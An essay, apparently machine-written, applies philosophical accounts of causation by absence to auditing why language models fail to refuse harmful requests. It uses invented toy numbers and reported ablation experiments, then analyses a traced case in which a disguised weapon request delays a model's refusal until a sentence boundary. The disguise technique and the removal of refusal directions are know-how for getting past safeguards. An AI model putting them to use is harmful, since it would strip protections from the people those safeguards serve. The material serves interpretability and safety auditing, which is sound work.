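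Something can stop a preventer while it is working or before it starts. The first pillar was already holding up its neighbour when the shove came. In the famines of 2017, which Clarke discusses in *Absence Causation for Causal Dispositionalists*, armed groups kept aid workers from delivering food that would have prevented deaths, so the food never began to keep anyone alive. In Skow's terms, the shove is "interrupting" double prevention and the armed groups' action is "blocking" double prevention. Skow counts only interrupting as causation, a view that is part of a wider dispute about whether absences can be causes.

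An auditor can use this distinction without taking a side in the dispute. If a refusal signal rose in a model's middle layers and later layers cancelled it, the middle layers will contain a trace of it. If something cancelled the harm signal before it could raise any refusal signal, the auditor won't find that trace and has to look for the harm signal earlier in the computation.

### A toy model

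A small formula with invented numbers makes the possibilities easier to tell apart:

P(refuse) = sigmoid(r − c), where r = −1 + 2 × max(0, h − s)

Here h is the strength of the harm signal, s is the strength of a suppressor that works against it, r is the strength of the resulting refusal signal, and c is the pull to comply. The function sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Softmax gives the same result with two options, so r and c behave like the logits of a refusal and an answer, and r − c is the log-odds of refusing.

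| State | h | s | c | r | r − c | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working refusal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Missing signal | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Suppressed signal | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Outcompeted signal | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 | −3 | 0.05 |

The chance of refusing is the same in all three failures, so counting refusals would not tell them apart. Measuring r would identify the outcompeted signal, because r is as high there as in the working refusal. Distinguishing the missing signal from the suppressed one would also require measuring h.

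The outcompeted signal is a counterexample to the argument's conclusion, because the inhibitor formed and nothing suppressed it, but the pull to comply was stronger. A complete explanation has to mention that pull. An auditor who looked only for a missing or suppressed inhibitor would find nothing wrong.

The toy model includes max(0, h − s) because many neural networks contain a similar step, called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) work on vision models, where researchers have paid far less attention to inhibition than to excitation. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, they point out that the ReLU makes inhibition hard to study. If a feature is at zero, we can't tell from its activity whether nothing excited it or something inhibited it, or how strong the inhibition was. In the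 toy model, a suppressor of 3 and a suppressor of 30 both reduce a harm signal of 3 to zero. Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time.

Suppression can also be partial. With h at 3, s at 1.5 and c at 2, the chance of refusing is 50%, and a single transcript shows only whether the model refused that time. Failures can also combine. With a weak suppressor (s = 1) and a moderately strong pull to comply (c = 5), the chance of refusing is 12%. The suppressor alone would leave it at 73%, and the stronger pull alone would leave it at 50%. An auditor looking for a single cause of that failure would have trouble, and real failures may well be mixtures of this kind.

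### When a suppressor is present but makes no difference

An active suppressor does not by itself explain why a model failed to refuse. If h is 0 and s is 3, the suppressor is active but has nothing to suppress, and the chance of refusing would be 5% even without it. Woodward makes the same point with an antidote, which can prevent a death if someone has taken poison. If nobody has, people do not regard the antidote as the reason anyone survived.

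A suppressor can also be redundant. Suppose the harm signal h is 3, the suppressor s is 3 and the pull to comply c is 8. Removing the suppressor leaves the chance of refusing at 5%, because the pull to comply still outweighs the harm signal. Reducing the pull to 2 also leaves the chance at 5%, because the suppressor still cancels the harm signal. Restoring the refusal requires changing both.

Hall's variant of the bomber story shows why this is easy to miss. The enemy pilot is waiting for orders when the escort shoots him down. The bombing depends on the escort's shot if his base would have ordered him to attack, but not if it would have ordered him home. The flight, the shot and the bombing can be exactly the same in both cases, which differ only in the intentions of people hundreds of miles away who never sent the order. Similarly, the activity of a suppressor in one run does not show what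 the model would have done without it. That depends on how strong the harm signal would then have been and on what opposed it.

### Two failures outside the three states

In the formula, the 2 stands for the connection between the harm signal and the refusal signal. If it were 0, r would stay at −1 however strong the harm signal was. A model might be in this condition for two quite different reasons.

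One possibility is that the signal forms but does not reach the parts of the model that control its response. A forum post on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports something like this for abstention. The model's internal activity clearly represents whether a question has an answer, but this representation is separate from the model's tendency to abstain. The post classes the model's failures as ignorance that could have been overcome, a category it borrows from theology. Teaching such a model to recognise unanswerable questions would not help much, since it can already do that.

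The other possibility is that the model never learned the behaviour. A base model that has had no safety training may represent harm quite well, because its training data includes a great deal about harmful things, but have no habit of refusing. The cause then lies in the training and not in anything that happened during the run. Explanations of failed refusals usually rely on comparison with a similar run in which the model did refuse, and an auditor has no such run to use here.

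A missing inhibitor and a suppressed one can look alike in a single response. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the model refuses other requests of the same kind. If it does, it has learned to refuse them, and something about this request suppressed the inhibitor.

### Whether answering is the default

There is good evidence that many models answer harmful requests by default. Without safety training, the Llama model that Qi and colleagues tested mostly gave harmful answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes refusal training as enabling models to decline some requests, where they would otherwise comply with all of them.

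*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A model refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, its usual inhibitor, from its internal activity, it refused 6.3%, or four of the 64. Removing the direction at just one layer lowered the average log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −4.1, a change in the same direction as the toy model's fall from 3 to −3.

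This does not quite establish that answering is the default. A response that isn't a refusal might be gibberish, and removing a direction from a model's activations puts the model in a state that an ordinary prompt might never produce. The researchers also do not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional, so the refusals that disappeared in this experiment may not represent every kind of refusal.

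In any case, defaults differ between models and between behaviours. Some models decline by default until a signal releases the answer, as at least one chat model appears to do with questions about named people. The toy model needs only a small change to describe them:

P(decline) = sigmoid(d − c), where d = 5 − 3k

Here k is a signal that the model knows the answer, and it inhibits declining. With c at 2, the chance of declining falls from 95% when k is 0 to 5% when k is 2. If the model makes something up when it should have declined, the likely explanation is that k was active when it shouldn't have been. The explanation is therefore an inhibitor that was present.

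The argument's conclusion is still literally true in this case, because k suppresses a signal that would have stopped the answer. But an auditor would need to look for a release signal that appeared, rather than the missing harm signal that may explain an answer from a model that answers by default. The lac operon is closer to a model that declines by default, because its repressor is active until lactose arrives.

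Instructions can also change the default. Suppose a bank tells its assistant to decline any question that isn't about banking, and the assistant answers a question about mortgage law in another country. A natural explanation is that something in the question led the assistant to treat it as a banking matter. Without the bank's instructions, the same model would have answered by default, and its answer wouldn't need that explanation.

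### Whether refusing stops the answer

At the first token, a refusal competes directly with an answer, because the probabilities must add up to one. A refusal signal can therefore block the answer by raising the logit of the refusing word, without a separate blocking mechanism.

Over a whole response, answering and refusing are less exclusive. A model can provide half of what the user asked for and decline the rest, or decline at first and then answer. The question "Why did nothing stop the answer?" is too coarse for these cases, because something may have stopped part of it. Flagging is a more serious exception, because a model can report a problem and still complete the task. A failure to flag something therefore usually isn't a failure to stop an answer.

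"Nothing stopped the answer" also means more than "it did not refuse", because it assumes that the model had an answer to give. Suppose a user asks a small model for dangerous chemistry far beyond its knowledge, and the model writes nonsense. The model did not refuse, but a working harm signal would not have blocked a dangerous answer, because the model could not produce one.

### Whether whatever stops an answer is an inhibitor

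If an inhibitor is any internal signal that makes an output less likely, then a signal that stops an answer is an inhibitor almost by definition. The factual question is whether researchers can identify such a signal, or whether the effect is spread too diffusely across the network for anyone to usefully name it.

Researchers have had some success finding what makes a model refuse harmful requests. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* used 64 prompts to rank about 261,000 connections between parts of a model by their contribution to refusal. When only the top 3,000, about 1%, kept their normal values, the model refused 95.3% of the prompts. When the researchers disabled those 3,000, it refused 20.3%. In a related test, disabling the same connections lowered the average log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −9.7. The researchers then restored a single number at each prompt token in layer 15, the position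 along the refusal direction, and the log-odds rose to 4.1. So in this model a rather compact signal can produce most of the refusal, at least as measured at the end of the prompt.

A model can also fail to answer because its tendency to answer was weak. In the toy model, when h is 0 and c is −4, the chance of refusing is 95% even though there is no harm signal. Similarly, a car can stop because the driver braked or because it ran out of fuel, and brake failure can explain a later failure to stop only if the brakes were what stopped the car before. If a model used to decline a request mainly because its tendency to answer was weak, and it answers after an update, the explanation may be that this tendency became stronger, rather than that an inhibitor went missing.

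### Inhibitor of what?

"Inhibitory" is relative to the output that someone has in mind. In the toy model the chance of answering is one minus the chance of refusing, which works out as:

P(answer) = sigmoid(c − r)

A stronger harm signal raises r, making a refusal more likely and an answer less likely, so it excites refusing and inhibits answering. "The model answered because an inhibitor was missing" and "the model failed to refuse because an exciter was missing" therefore describe the same fact, and part of the argument's conclusion is a matter of wording. If auditors habitually asked "what would have produced the refusal?", they would describe the same models in terms of missing excitatory signals.

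The same ambiguity affects the behaviours themselves. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), which analyses how ideas of what is normal shape judgments about causes, notes that it is not always clear what counts as a positive event and what as an omission. For example, an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath may have survived because she did something or because she didn't breathe. Refusing is similarly ambiguous, because the model writes an apology and also omits the answer.

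A harm signal that forms and is then suppressed still differs from one that never forms, whichever output the auditor chooses to describe. In the toy model, h is 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. The ReLU step also creates an asymmetry that relabelling the outputs would not remove. A feature at zero contributes nothing to later layers, and pushing it further down has no effect.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* shows that different views about whether omissions are causes can all fit the same causal structure, depending on which states one treats as normal. People have some freedom in choosing what counts as normal, but much less in deciding what a particular model's default is, because they can test what it does without a harm signal. A company may regard refusal as the normal response to a request for malware even though its model answers by default.

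An auditor can avoid most of the confusion by naming the output along with the inhibitor. "The signal that inhibits answering did not form" is clearer than "inhibition failed", which could also mean that a suppressor of the harm signal was too weak. A weak suppressor would have made a refusal more likely.

### When there was nothing to release

Some questions about why a model did not do something have little to do with inhibitors. When a model fails to solve a mathematics problem, it usually lacks a necessary ability, or has the ability but nothing in the prompt activated it. It may also be true that the model gave a wrong answer because nothing inhibited that answer, but inhibiting it would only have produced another wrong answer or no answer.

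As Woodward points out about preventers, removing an obstacle leads to an outcome only if something is already there to bring it about. Gravity pulls the leaning pillar down once its support is gone. Similarly, a chat model is trained to answer, so a missing inhibitor can be a good explanation of why it complied with a harmful request. But it has no comparable default of producing correct proofs.

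Even the lac operon needs more than the removal of its repressor to produce much enzyme. *Two styles of transcriptional control of the lac operon*, a UMBC teaching page, describes it as under both negative and positive control. When glucose is plentiful, the cell makes little of the enzymes even if lactose has inactivated the repressor, because a separate activator isn't helping to start transcription. Someone who looked only at the repressor would find it inactive and miss the cause of the low enzyme production, which is a lack of excitation.

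A model may not produce a behaviour because something inhibited it or because there was nothing to inhibit. For example, a model that does not mention an error in a spreadsheet may have detected it but left it out, perhaps because its instructions asked for a short reply. Removing that inhibitor would let the comment through. Alternatively, the model may never have compared the two columns that disagree, so it had no comment to leave out. Poor results on a task can also have either cause. If a model can solve a problem but gives a wrong answer because something in the prompt inhibits the correct one, the explanation again names an inhibitor that was present. The score alone would not distinguish this model from one that can't solve the problem.

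## Choosing among the many absent signals

When a missing signal explains why a model did not refuse, other signals were missing too. In *Circuit Tracing*, about a hundred of up to 30 million features were active at any one token, so almost all were absent. Many of the absent features could have produced a refusal if they had been strong enough. Adding a "sexual content" feature made one small model refuse to discuss hugging, but it would be odd to explain an ordinary answer about hugging by the absence of that feature. An auditor therefore needs a reason to cite one absent signal and leave out the others.

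Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with the example of a gardener who fails to water the plants, which then die. The Queen didn't water the plants either, and they would have lived if she had, yet nobody says they died because of her. Tiehen, in *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*, calls the gardener case the stock example of supposed causation by omission. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, give a similar example about the Queen and milk left out of the fridge.

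Knowing the laws of nature isn't enough to choose which absence to cite. A plant turns yellow without sunlight, but as Lavelle and colleagues point out, artificial light would also have kept it green, and the laws give no reason to cite the lack of sunlight rather than the lack of artificial light. Similarly, an auditor who knew every weight in a network would still have to choose among the absent signals.

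### Whether absences cause anything

One response is to deny that absences cause anything. For Beebee (2004), causation is a relation between events, and an event that never happened can't stand in a relation to anything. In her example, Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, then stops, and the orchids die. Beebee holds that "Flora's failure to water the orchids caused their death" is false, but that "the orchids died because Flora failed to water them" is true. As in Varzi's account of the gas explosion, the true sentence describes what the causal history did not include. It also describes how things would have gone if Flora had watered the orchids.

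An attribution graph leaves out signals that never formed, so it looks rather like Beebee's network of events. On her view, an auditor could accept the graph as a complete record of the causes in a run and still explain the outcome by the absence of a signal.

But this doesn't help the auditor choose. Beebee accepts that the orchids also died because you, the reader, failed to water them. Both explanations are true, but in most conversations only Flora's failure is an adequate explanation, because the person asking wants to know whom to blame. Beebee also says that she attended a seminar because no hungry polar bear attacked her, which is true but unlikely to satisfy anyone who asked why she went.

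Other philosophers give absences a larger role:

- Phil Dowe calls the relation "quasi-causation". Not watering the orchids quasi-caused their death because watering them would have prevented it.
- Jonathan Schaffer builds a contrast into causation itself. Not watering the orchids, rather than watering them, caused them to die rather than live.
- David Lewis accepted that absences are causes, including the absence of nerve gas from the room, which is keeping us alive. He thought most of these causes were simply not worth mentioning.

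Schaffer points out that causation through absences is common, and that firing a gun and moving a limb both involve it. Meadows (2024), in *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated*, adds that denying it would mean rejecting well-confirmed medical claims, for example that a lack of insulin can cause a coma. He concludes that the burden of proof is on those who deny absence causation.

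But the Queen's watering would also have prevented the deaths, so she quasi-caused them by Dowe's test, and she can replace Flora in Schaffer's formula. Lewis's view also fits poorly with what people say. *Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* (2025) points out that people leave the Dalai Lama out when they explain why Flora's plant died and, if asked, deny that his failure to water it was a cause.

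The dispute over whether absences can be causes matters less for language models, because an absent feature still has a value, usually zero, and the network computes with zero as it does with any other value. *The Absent Relata Problem* (Botterill and Lavelle, 2013) defends absences as causes by treating talk of them as loose reference to actual states of affairs. "The harm signal was missing" fits this account well, since it refers loosely to numbers that the model did compute. An auditor would run the same experiments whether they say the missing signal "caused" the answer or only "explains" it.

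*Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* looks for a physical difference between the absences that count as causes and those that don't. Some people are born with a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart, which leaves them short of oxygen. A Gore-Tex patch would have prevented this, but the paper counts only the missing heart tissue as a cause, not the missing patch, because a hole is an absence of whatever surrounds it. The proposal works for holes, but it can't separate a missing harm signal from a missing sarcasm signal, because both would have consisted of numbers in the same list.

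### Selecting by what is normal

People seem to choose which absences to cite as causes by what is normal or required. Flora's failure to water the orchids stands out because she usually waters them. In Beebee's example, a man ignores his dog's eye disease and the dog goes blind. We blame the owner's neglect rather than a stranger's, even if he has always neglected the dog, because owners have a duty of care.

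Sarah McGrath made this into a theory of causation. As *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen, 2022) restates it, an absence causes an effect if the effect depends on the absence and the missing thing would have been a normal way to prevent the effect. "Normal" can refer to statistics, morality, local custom or proper functioning, so an alarm clock's failure to ring can cause someone to be late.

A similar but older idea is that of a privation, the lack of something that ought to be there. Lack of sight is a privation in a horse but not in a stone. In *Privative causality*, Haldane (2007) argues that we need causal explanations that cite such deficiencies.

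Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask what purpose such selection serves, and argue that judgments about causes tend to pick out good targets for intervention. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Only the second thought can help her do better next time.

In one experiment, people read a story about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. Although the professor and the assistant have the same causal role in the story, readers agreed that the professor caused the problem, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 7, and disagreed that the assistant did.

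Norms are a poor guide to which internal signals a model should have. A developer's policy may require the model to refuse a request, but it doesn't specify which of 30 million features should be active. The idea of a privation has the same difficulty. We know what a horse's eye is supposed to do, but we don't know this for each feature, because nobody designed the features one by one. An auditor could say that a harm signal "should" have formed because it forms on similar requests, but that judgement already relies on a comparison with other runs.

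Norms can also conflict. Beebee imagines that Flora waters her neighbour's orchids every day but stops after a month, as she always does with favours. Stopping is normal for Flora but not for someone who has been watering the orchids every day. Similarly, if a model rarely detects harm in some language, a missing harm signal in that language is statistically normal but abnormal under the developer's policy.

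Vaassen objects that normal absences can be steps in a causal chain. In a single-action revolver, the shooter first cocks the hammer, and a part called the sear holds it back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the gun fires. The sear is not supposed to block the hammer at that point, but the fact that it doesn't is still part of why the gun fired. McGrath's theory can handle this case, because the sear would normally have prevented the shot if nobody had pulled the trigger.

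A double-action revolver is harder for her account to explain. One pull of the trigger both cocks and releases the hammer, so the sear could block the hammer and prevent the shot only by malfunctioning. Such a block is not a normal way to prevent the shot, but its absence still seems to help cause the shot.

Some models similarly decline to answer by default until they recognise a name. A question about a famous person removes the signal to decline. That absence is normal and desirable, and it helps explain why the model answers correctly. An auditor who considered only abnormal absences would miss this part of the explanation.

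### Selecting by contrast

Contrastive explanation treats a why-question as being about why one thing happened rather than another. Lavelle and colleagues introduce it with the example "Why did Bob fly to Paris?", which can mean why he flew rather than took the train, or why he went to Paris rather than somewhere else, and each meaning calls for a different answer.

The philosopher Peter Lipton's "Difference Condition" requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

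Suppose Neil got food poisoning and Mary, who ate at the same restaurant, did not. P is Neil's illness, Q would have been Mary's illness, and not-Q is her staying well. If Neil ate a bad oyster and Mary did not, eating the oyster meets the condition. The chef's failure to throw away the whole delivery does not, because it is part of both histories.

Under Lipton's wording, something must be present in the history of P for the explanation to cite it. Lavelle and colleagues also allow the explanation to cite something absent from that history but present in the other. Suppose two brothers go to sea, and Roger gets scurvy but Giles does not. Giles ate fresh fruit and Roger didn't, so the lack of fruit explains why Roger, rather than Giles, fell ill. The explanation doesn't need to mention vitamin pills, because neither brother took them.

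This also explains why we leave out the Queen. When we ask why Flora's orchids died, we have in mind a history in which they lived because Flora kept watering them. The Queen doesn't water them in that history either, so her not watering them isn't a difference between the two histories. If someone had asked why the palace orchids lived and Flora's died, and the Queen waters the palace orchids herself, it might be worth mentioning that she doesn't water Flora's.

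Similarly, the absence of nerve gas explains why we are alive if people in the next room are dying of nerve gas and we aren't immune to it. Without such a comparison, "why are we alive?" doesn't specify which of the many possible deaths we are asking about. "Why did the model not refuse to give a pasta recipe?" has the same problem until someone produces a case where it did refuse.

Comparing two outcomes is more complicated when both belong to one occasion, because only one of them happened. We can compare the actual histories of Roger and Giles, but for orchids that died, we have to construct a history in which they lived and decide where it departs from what happened. In the milk story, Clover left the milk out because a phone call about a job interview distracted her. The alternative history could begin with Clover putting the milk away, or earlier, with the phone not ringing. Lavelle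 and colleagues allow both explanations and suggest that the earlier one may be better.

Auditors have an advantage over philosophers here because they can rerun a model with one thing changed, but they still have to decide where to make the change. Suppose a harm signal failed to form in an early layer, and a refusal signal then failed to form in a middle layer. Both absences distinguish the run from one that ended in refusal. The missing refusal signal is closer to the output, but the developer learns more about what to repair from the missing harm signal.

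### A rule for models

Applied to models, the contrastive account suggests a working rule. Cite an absent signal as the reason a behaviour did not occur only if:

- the signal is present in a comparison run where the behaviour does occur;
- it has a strength there that the model normally reaches;
- the difference matters to the outcome.

Requiring a comparison run removes most of the 30 million candidates, because most features are inactive in both runs. It also shortens the lists that made non-refusals hard to explain. In the invented model with three routes to refusal, a complete explanation had to mention every failed route. If the model refused in the comparison run because it recognised harm, and neither run had a trigger word or a standing instruction, the missing harm signal explains the difference. The other two absences remain part of the complete explanation, but they don't explain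 why the runs differed.

The limit on strength exists because a researcher can force a feature to many times its usual value. A large enough push in almost any direction may disrupt a model's output, and it shows little about the states that ordinary prompts produce. A very strange comparison prompt could also produce an abnormal value, even if the researcher doesn't force the feature.

Beebee considers a similar restriction for absences in general, under which an absence counts only if the missing event happens in a possible world reasonably close to ours. She objects that any cut-off would be arbitrary. A cut-off for features, such as the 99th percentile of their strength on ordinary text, is arbitrary too. But an auditor can give useful information without a cut-off by reporting the measured strength, for example that the refusal returns at a strength that half of all harmful requests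 reach.

Lavelle and colleagues use a test called difference closure to check that the difference matters. They ask whether the other outcome would have followed if the history of the actual outcome had been like the history of the other one in the relevant respect. In their example, a housekeeper admits that he didn't water a plant but points out that it had a fatal fungal disease. Watering would not have saved the plant, so his failure to water it doesn't explain its death.

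To test whether a missing signal explains why a model answered instead of refusing, an auditor can add the signal to that run and sample many responses, with suitable controls. If the refusal rate doesn't rise, the signal may be irrelevant. Its absence may also be one of two differences that are each enough to prevent a refusal, so the auditor should try removing both differences together before ruling out either.

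### Two comparison runs, two answers

Suppose a hardware shop has a chat assistant on its website. A user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and the assistant explains how. The shop's auditor asks why the assistant did not refuse and tries two comparison runs.

In run A, the user adds that the car belongs to a neighbour who is on holiday. In run B, the user's message is the original one, but the shop has instructed the assistant to decline any question that isn't about its stock. Let the chance of refusing be:

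P(refuse) = sigmoid(r − 2), where r = −1 + 2h + 2f + 0.25x

h is the harm signal, f is a signal from the standing instruction, and x is a sarcasm feature that pushes weakly towards refusal. A holiday feature has no effect on refusal. All the numbers are invented.

| Signal | Original run | Run A | Run B | Highest normal strength | Chance of refusing with the signal added to the original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
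| Harm | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Standing instruction | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Sarcasm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Holiday | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the effect of adding each signal to the original run at its strength in the comparison run, or at its highest normal strength for sarcasm. With nothing added, the original run has a 5% chance of ending in a refusal.

Adding the sarcasm feature at a strength of 24, six times its normal maximum, would also have produced a 95% chance of refusal. The rule excludes this feature because it is absent from both comparison runs. The holiday feature does distinguish run A from the original, but adding it has no effect.

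That leaves two good answers. One, based on the comparison with run A, is that the assistant did not refuse because no harm signal formed. This answer is useful to the company that trains the model because it shows that the model's recognition of harm depends on the user saying whose car it is. The company might train the model to be more careful with ambiguous requests, but the model would then refuse some drivers who have locked themselves out.

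If we compare this run with run B, we can explain the lack of a refusal by the lack of an instruction to keep to the shop's stock. This explanation is more useful to the shop, which can add the instruction right away. But it doesn't show what the model recognises as harmful, and it won't help any other business that uses the model.

### Whether the auditor's policy decides the cause

Someone might object that the auditor has now decided the cause. Even though the model's computation is the same either way, an auditor who thinks the model should detect theft will choose run A and blame the model's training, while one who thinks the shop should restrict its assistant will choose run B and blame the shop.

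The auditor's policy determines which question to ask, but the answer depends on the model. Choosing run A does not guarantee that the runs will differ in the harm signal. If the signal had been at 3 in both runs and a suppressor had been active only in the original, the auditor would have to give up the missing-signal explanation, whichever policy had led to it. The two answers in the example don't conflict either, because auditors who favour either policy could repeat both experiments and get the same results.

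We can read the pen experiment the same way. The professor's taking a pen makes the difference if we compare what happened with a morning when everyone obeyed the rules, but the assistant's taking one does if we compare it with a morning when the assistant was off sick. Most readers probably make the first comparison, because the story includes the rules.

The reply is sound, but the auditor still influences the answer. A company protecting its reputation could report only run B without stating anything false. The remedy is to name the comparison run along with the answer, and preferably to choose it before seeing the results. Even an honest choice can mislead, because the two prompts may differ in ways the auditor did not intend. A comparison prompt has misled researchers in practice.

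### When the difference is a matter of chance

In run A the model refuses 95 times in 100. Suppose the auditor sends the same messages again and gets an answer. Until the first random draw, this run was identical to the ones that ended in refusal.

In "Causal Explanation" (1986), Lewis allowed that we can explain a chance event by giving information about its causal history. But he argued that we can't explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, because the other outcome would have had the same history. Lipton's condition gives the same result, since there is no difference to cite.

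One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to guarantee what it explains. Mellor (2004) points out that smoking causes cancer even though many smokers never get it. Such causes still explain their effects, and people can use them to produce or avoid those effects. This supports the half of Lewis's view that allows explanations of chance events. It doesn't show why one smoker got cancer and another with an identical history did not.

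A better reply compares run A with a more explicit request. Suppose that request raises the harm signal to 4, which is still within its normal range. The chance of refusing is then 99.3%. The weaker signal in run A explains why the model fails to refuse about 5% of the time rather than less than 1%.

The auditor can also estimate whether a stronger signal would have prevented the single failure. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below its chance of refusing. At a strength of 3, the model answers when the number is above 0.953. At a strength of 4, it answers only when the number is above 0.993. About 86% of the draws that lead to an answer at strength 3 would therefore lead to a refusal at strength 4, so the stronger signal would probably, but not certainly, have prevented this failure.

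It is also doubtful whether the draw is a matter of chance in Lewis's sense. Most software computes its "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed, so a different seed can distinguish a run that ended in an answer from one that ended in a refusal. The seed meets Lipton's condition, but it is useful mainly for reproducing the run. Choosing a better seed would not make the model safer, because the next user's run will use a different one.

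The runs differ once the first word is sampled. If the model has written "Here" instead of "I", its later activity reflects that word, and signals that accompany a refusal may be absent for the rest of the response. An auditor who averaged the activity over whole responses could easily mistake the absence of those signals for the cause of the answer, when they were absent because the model had already begun to answer.

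## A refusal that came late because the harm was not recognised

Sometimes a model starts to answer a harmful request and then refuses. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one such response from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The user asked how to make a weapon but disguised its name, so the model had to assemble the name from parts. The model wrote the name and a sentence that began to give instructions, then refused at the start of the next sentence.

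The refusal came late for a model of this kind. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a chat model that doesn't reason before it answers settles whether to refuse at the boundary between the user's message and its own, because its first tokens are already part of the answer. Here the model didn't refuse at that boundary or at several later points where it could have. Lindsey and colleagues examined these points in turn and found different reasons why it didn't refuse.

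When given the same request without the disguise, the model refused immediately. In the graph for that refusal, features for the weapon combine with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These combine with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant to activate more general features for harmful requests and refusals, which raise the logit of "I".

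The combination matters because neither half is harmful alone. People ask how to make all sorts of things, and they ask about weapons for harmless reasons. Similarly, in another example from the study, the model declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed, but it will write one for either product alone.

The researchers suggest that a model learns about particular kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that later training connects this knowledge to general "harmful request" features. If so, a request has to activate features for a particular kind of harm before the general features respond. This hypothesis is based on one model, and the late refusal is one of the cases where their method worked. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

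### Before the first word

Although the model's first token was the weapon's name, the attribution graph for that token suggests that the model had not identified the weapon while reading the prompt. Several groups of features each extracted one piece of the disguised word and raised the logits of tokens containing that piece. The pieces came together only in the output, and nothing in the graph combined them into a representation of the weapon.

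Suppose three groups of features each cover a different piece of a name, and each group adds 2 to the logit of every token that has its piece in the right place. The token with all three pieces gains 6, and a token with only two gains 4. If the two tokens started with equal logits, the complete name is now about seven times as likely as the other token, although no feature represents the whole word. In the real run, one of the groups did not support the correct token as expected, and the model had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong.

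The model failed to refuse at the first token because it had not formed a representation of the weapon, so it had no harmful request to recognise. Around the start of the assistant's turn, two features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals were still active, but at only about 2% of their level in the direct request. A less specific feature that is often active around refusals reached 30% of its level there.

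Other models can recognise harm earlier. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found signs of concern about safety in a medical model while it was still reading 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, and found no such signs for the 20 harmless requests. Signs of the refusal itself mostly appeared only when the model began to write. Claude, by contrast, did not even recognise the harm until it had written part of its response.

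### After the weapon's name

Once the model had written the name, it no longer had to assemble it, because the name was now part of the text it was reading, but it still didn't refuse. The graphs for the next few tokens show copying, grammar and the repetition of earlier patterns, with no strong route towards a refusal. They explain where the words came from but, as Lindsey and colleagues say, not why the features that had produced a refusal in the direct request stayed inactive.

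They therefore looked at the features' activity directly. Two plausible candidates related to harm or refusal were active on the weapon's name, but only at about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reached in the direct request.

The comparison also suggested why the model did not recognise the harm sooner. Features for the weapon and for a "how to" request were active, but features for making the weapon were not. Those became active a few tokens later, when the model restated the request in its own words. The researchers hypothesise that the model had represented the topic and the request for instructions, but that attention had not yet combined them.

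To test this, they added one of the missing features at the weapon's name, at 10 times the level it reached later in the response. The "harmful request" features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. They also added early-layer features for the weapon in general, at a range of strengths. This raised the chance of refusal from almost zero to at most 6%, though it could make the refusal come earlier, before the next sentence.

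The contrast between the two experiments is the study's best evidence that the specific feature matters. If any strong push towards the topic were enough to produce a refusal, the general features should have produced one too.

But 10 times is a lot. The features for making the weapon later stood at about 80% of their level in the direct request, so the added feature was at roughly eight times the level that had accompanied an ordinary refusal. This clearly breaks the rule that a missing signal should count only at a strength the model normally reaches. In the same paper's work on unknown names, the researchers take the need for very strong interventions as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The reason may be harmless here, since several features probably do this job together and a researcher who adds only one has to add it more strongly. Adding the whole group at its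 normal strength would be a fairer test. The result shows that this feature can produce a refusal at that point, but not that its ordinary level would have been enough.

The disguised request also included instructions about how to respond, which the direct one did not. The steering experiment helps control for this difference because it changes one feature within the disguised run and keeps the prompt the same.

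### Partway through the sentence

After restating the request, the model represented what the user wanted fairly well. Both features for making the weapon were at about 80% of their comparison level, but the model still had only about a 5% chance of writing "I" and going on to refuse.

Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies, one to refuse the request and one to complete the explanation the model had begun. A 5% chance is a log-odds of about −2.9, almost the same as in the toy model's failures, and this failure looks like the toy model's case in which the signal was outcompeted. The classification isn't certain, because the 80% figure is for features that represent the request, and a refusal signal further along could still have been weaker than usual.

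When the disguise was varied slightly, the model was very likely to refuse at this same point. A few words later in the original response, about 30% of continuations avoided giving instructions by turning the sentence into a vague statement and declining. Part of the rise from 5% may come from a wider definition, because the 5% covers only refusals that open with one particular token, while the 30% covers continuations that decline in the middle of a sentence.

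Once the model had named a first specific detail, it was very unlikely to refuse before the end of the sentence or clause. The researchers examined every plausible alternative token at each later position by hand, and whichever one the model produced, it was very likely to continue the instructions. Refusing sooner would have meant stopping in the middle of a grammatical phrase, which models rarely do.

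### At the sentence boundary

The model began its next sentence with "However" and then refused. In the graph for that word, features for harmful requests combine with features for the start of a new sentence. The harmful-request features get their input from weapon-making features that were active on the model's own text. This suggests the model could have refused slightly earlier if the grammar had allowed it.

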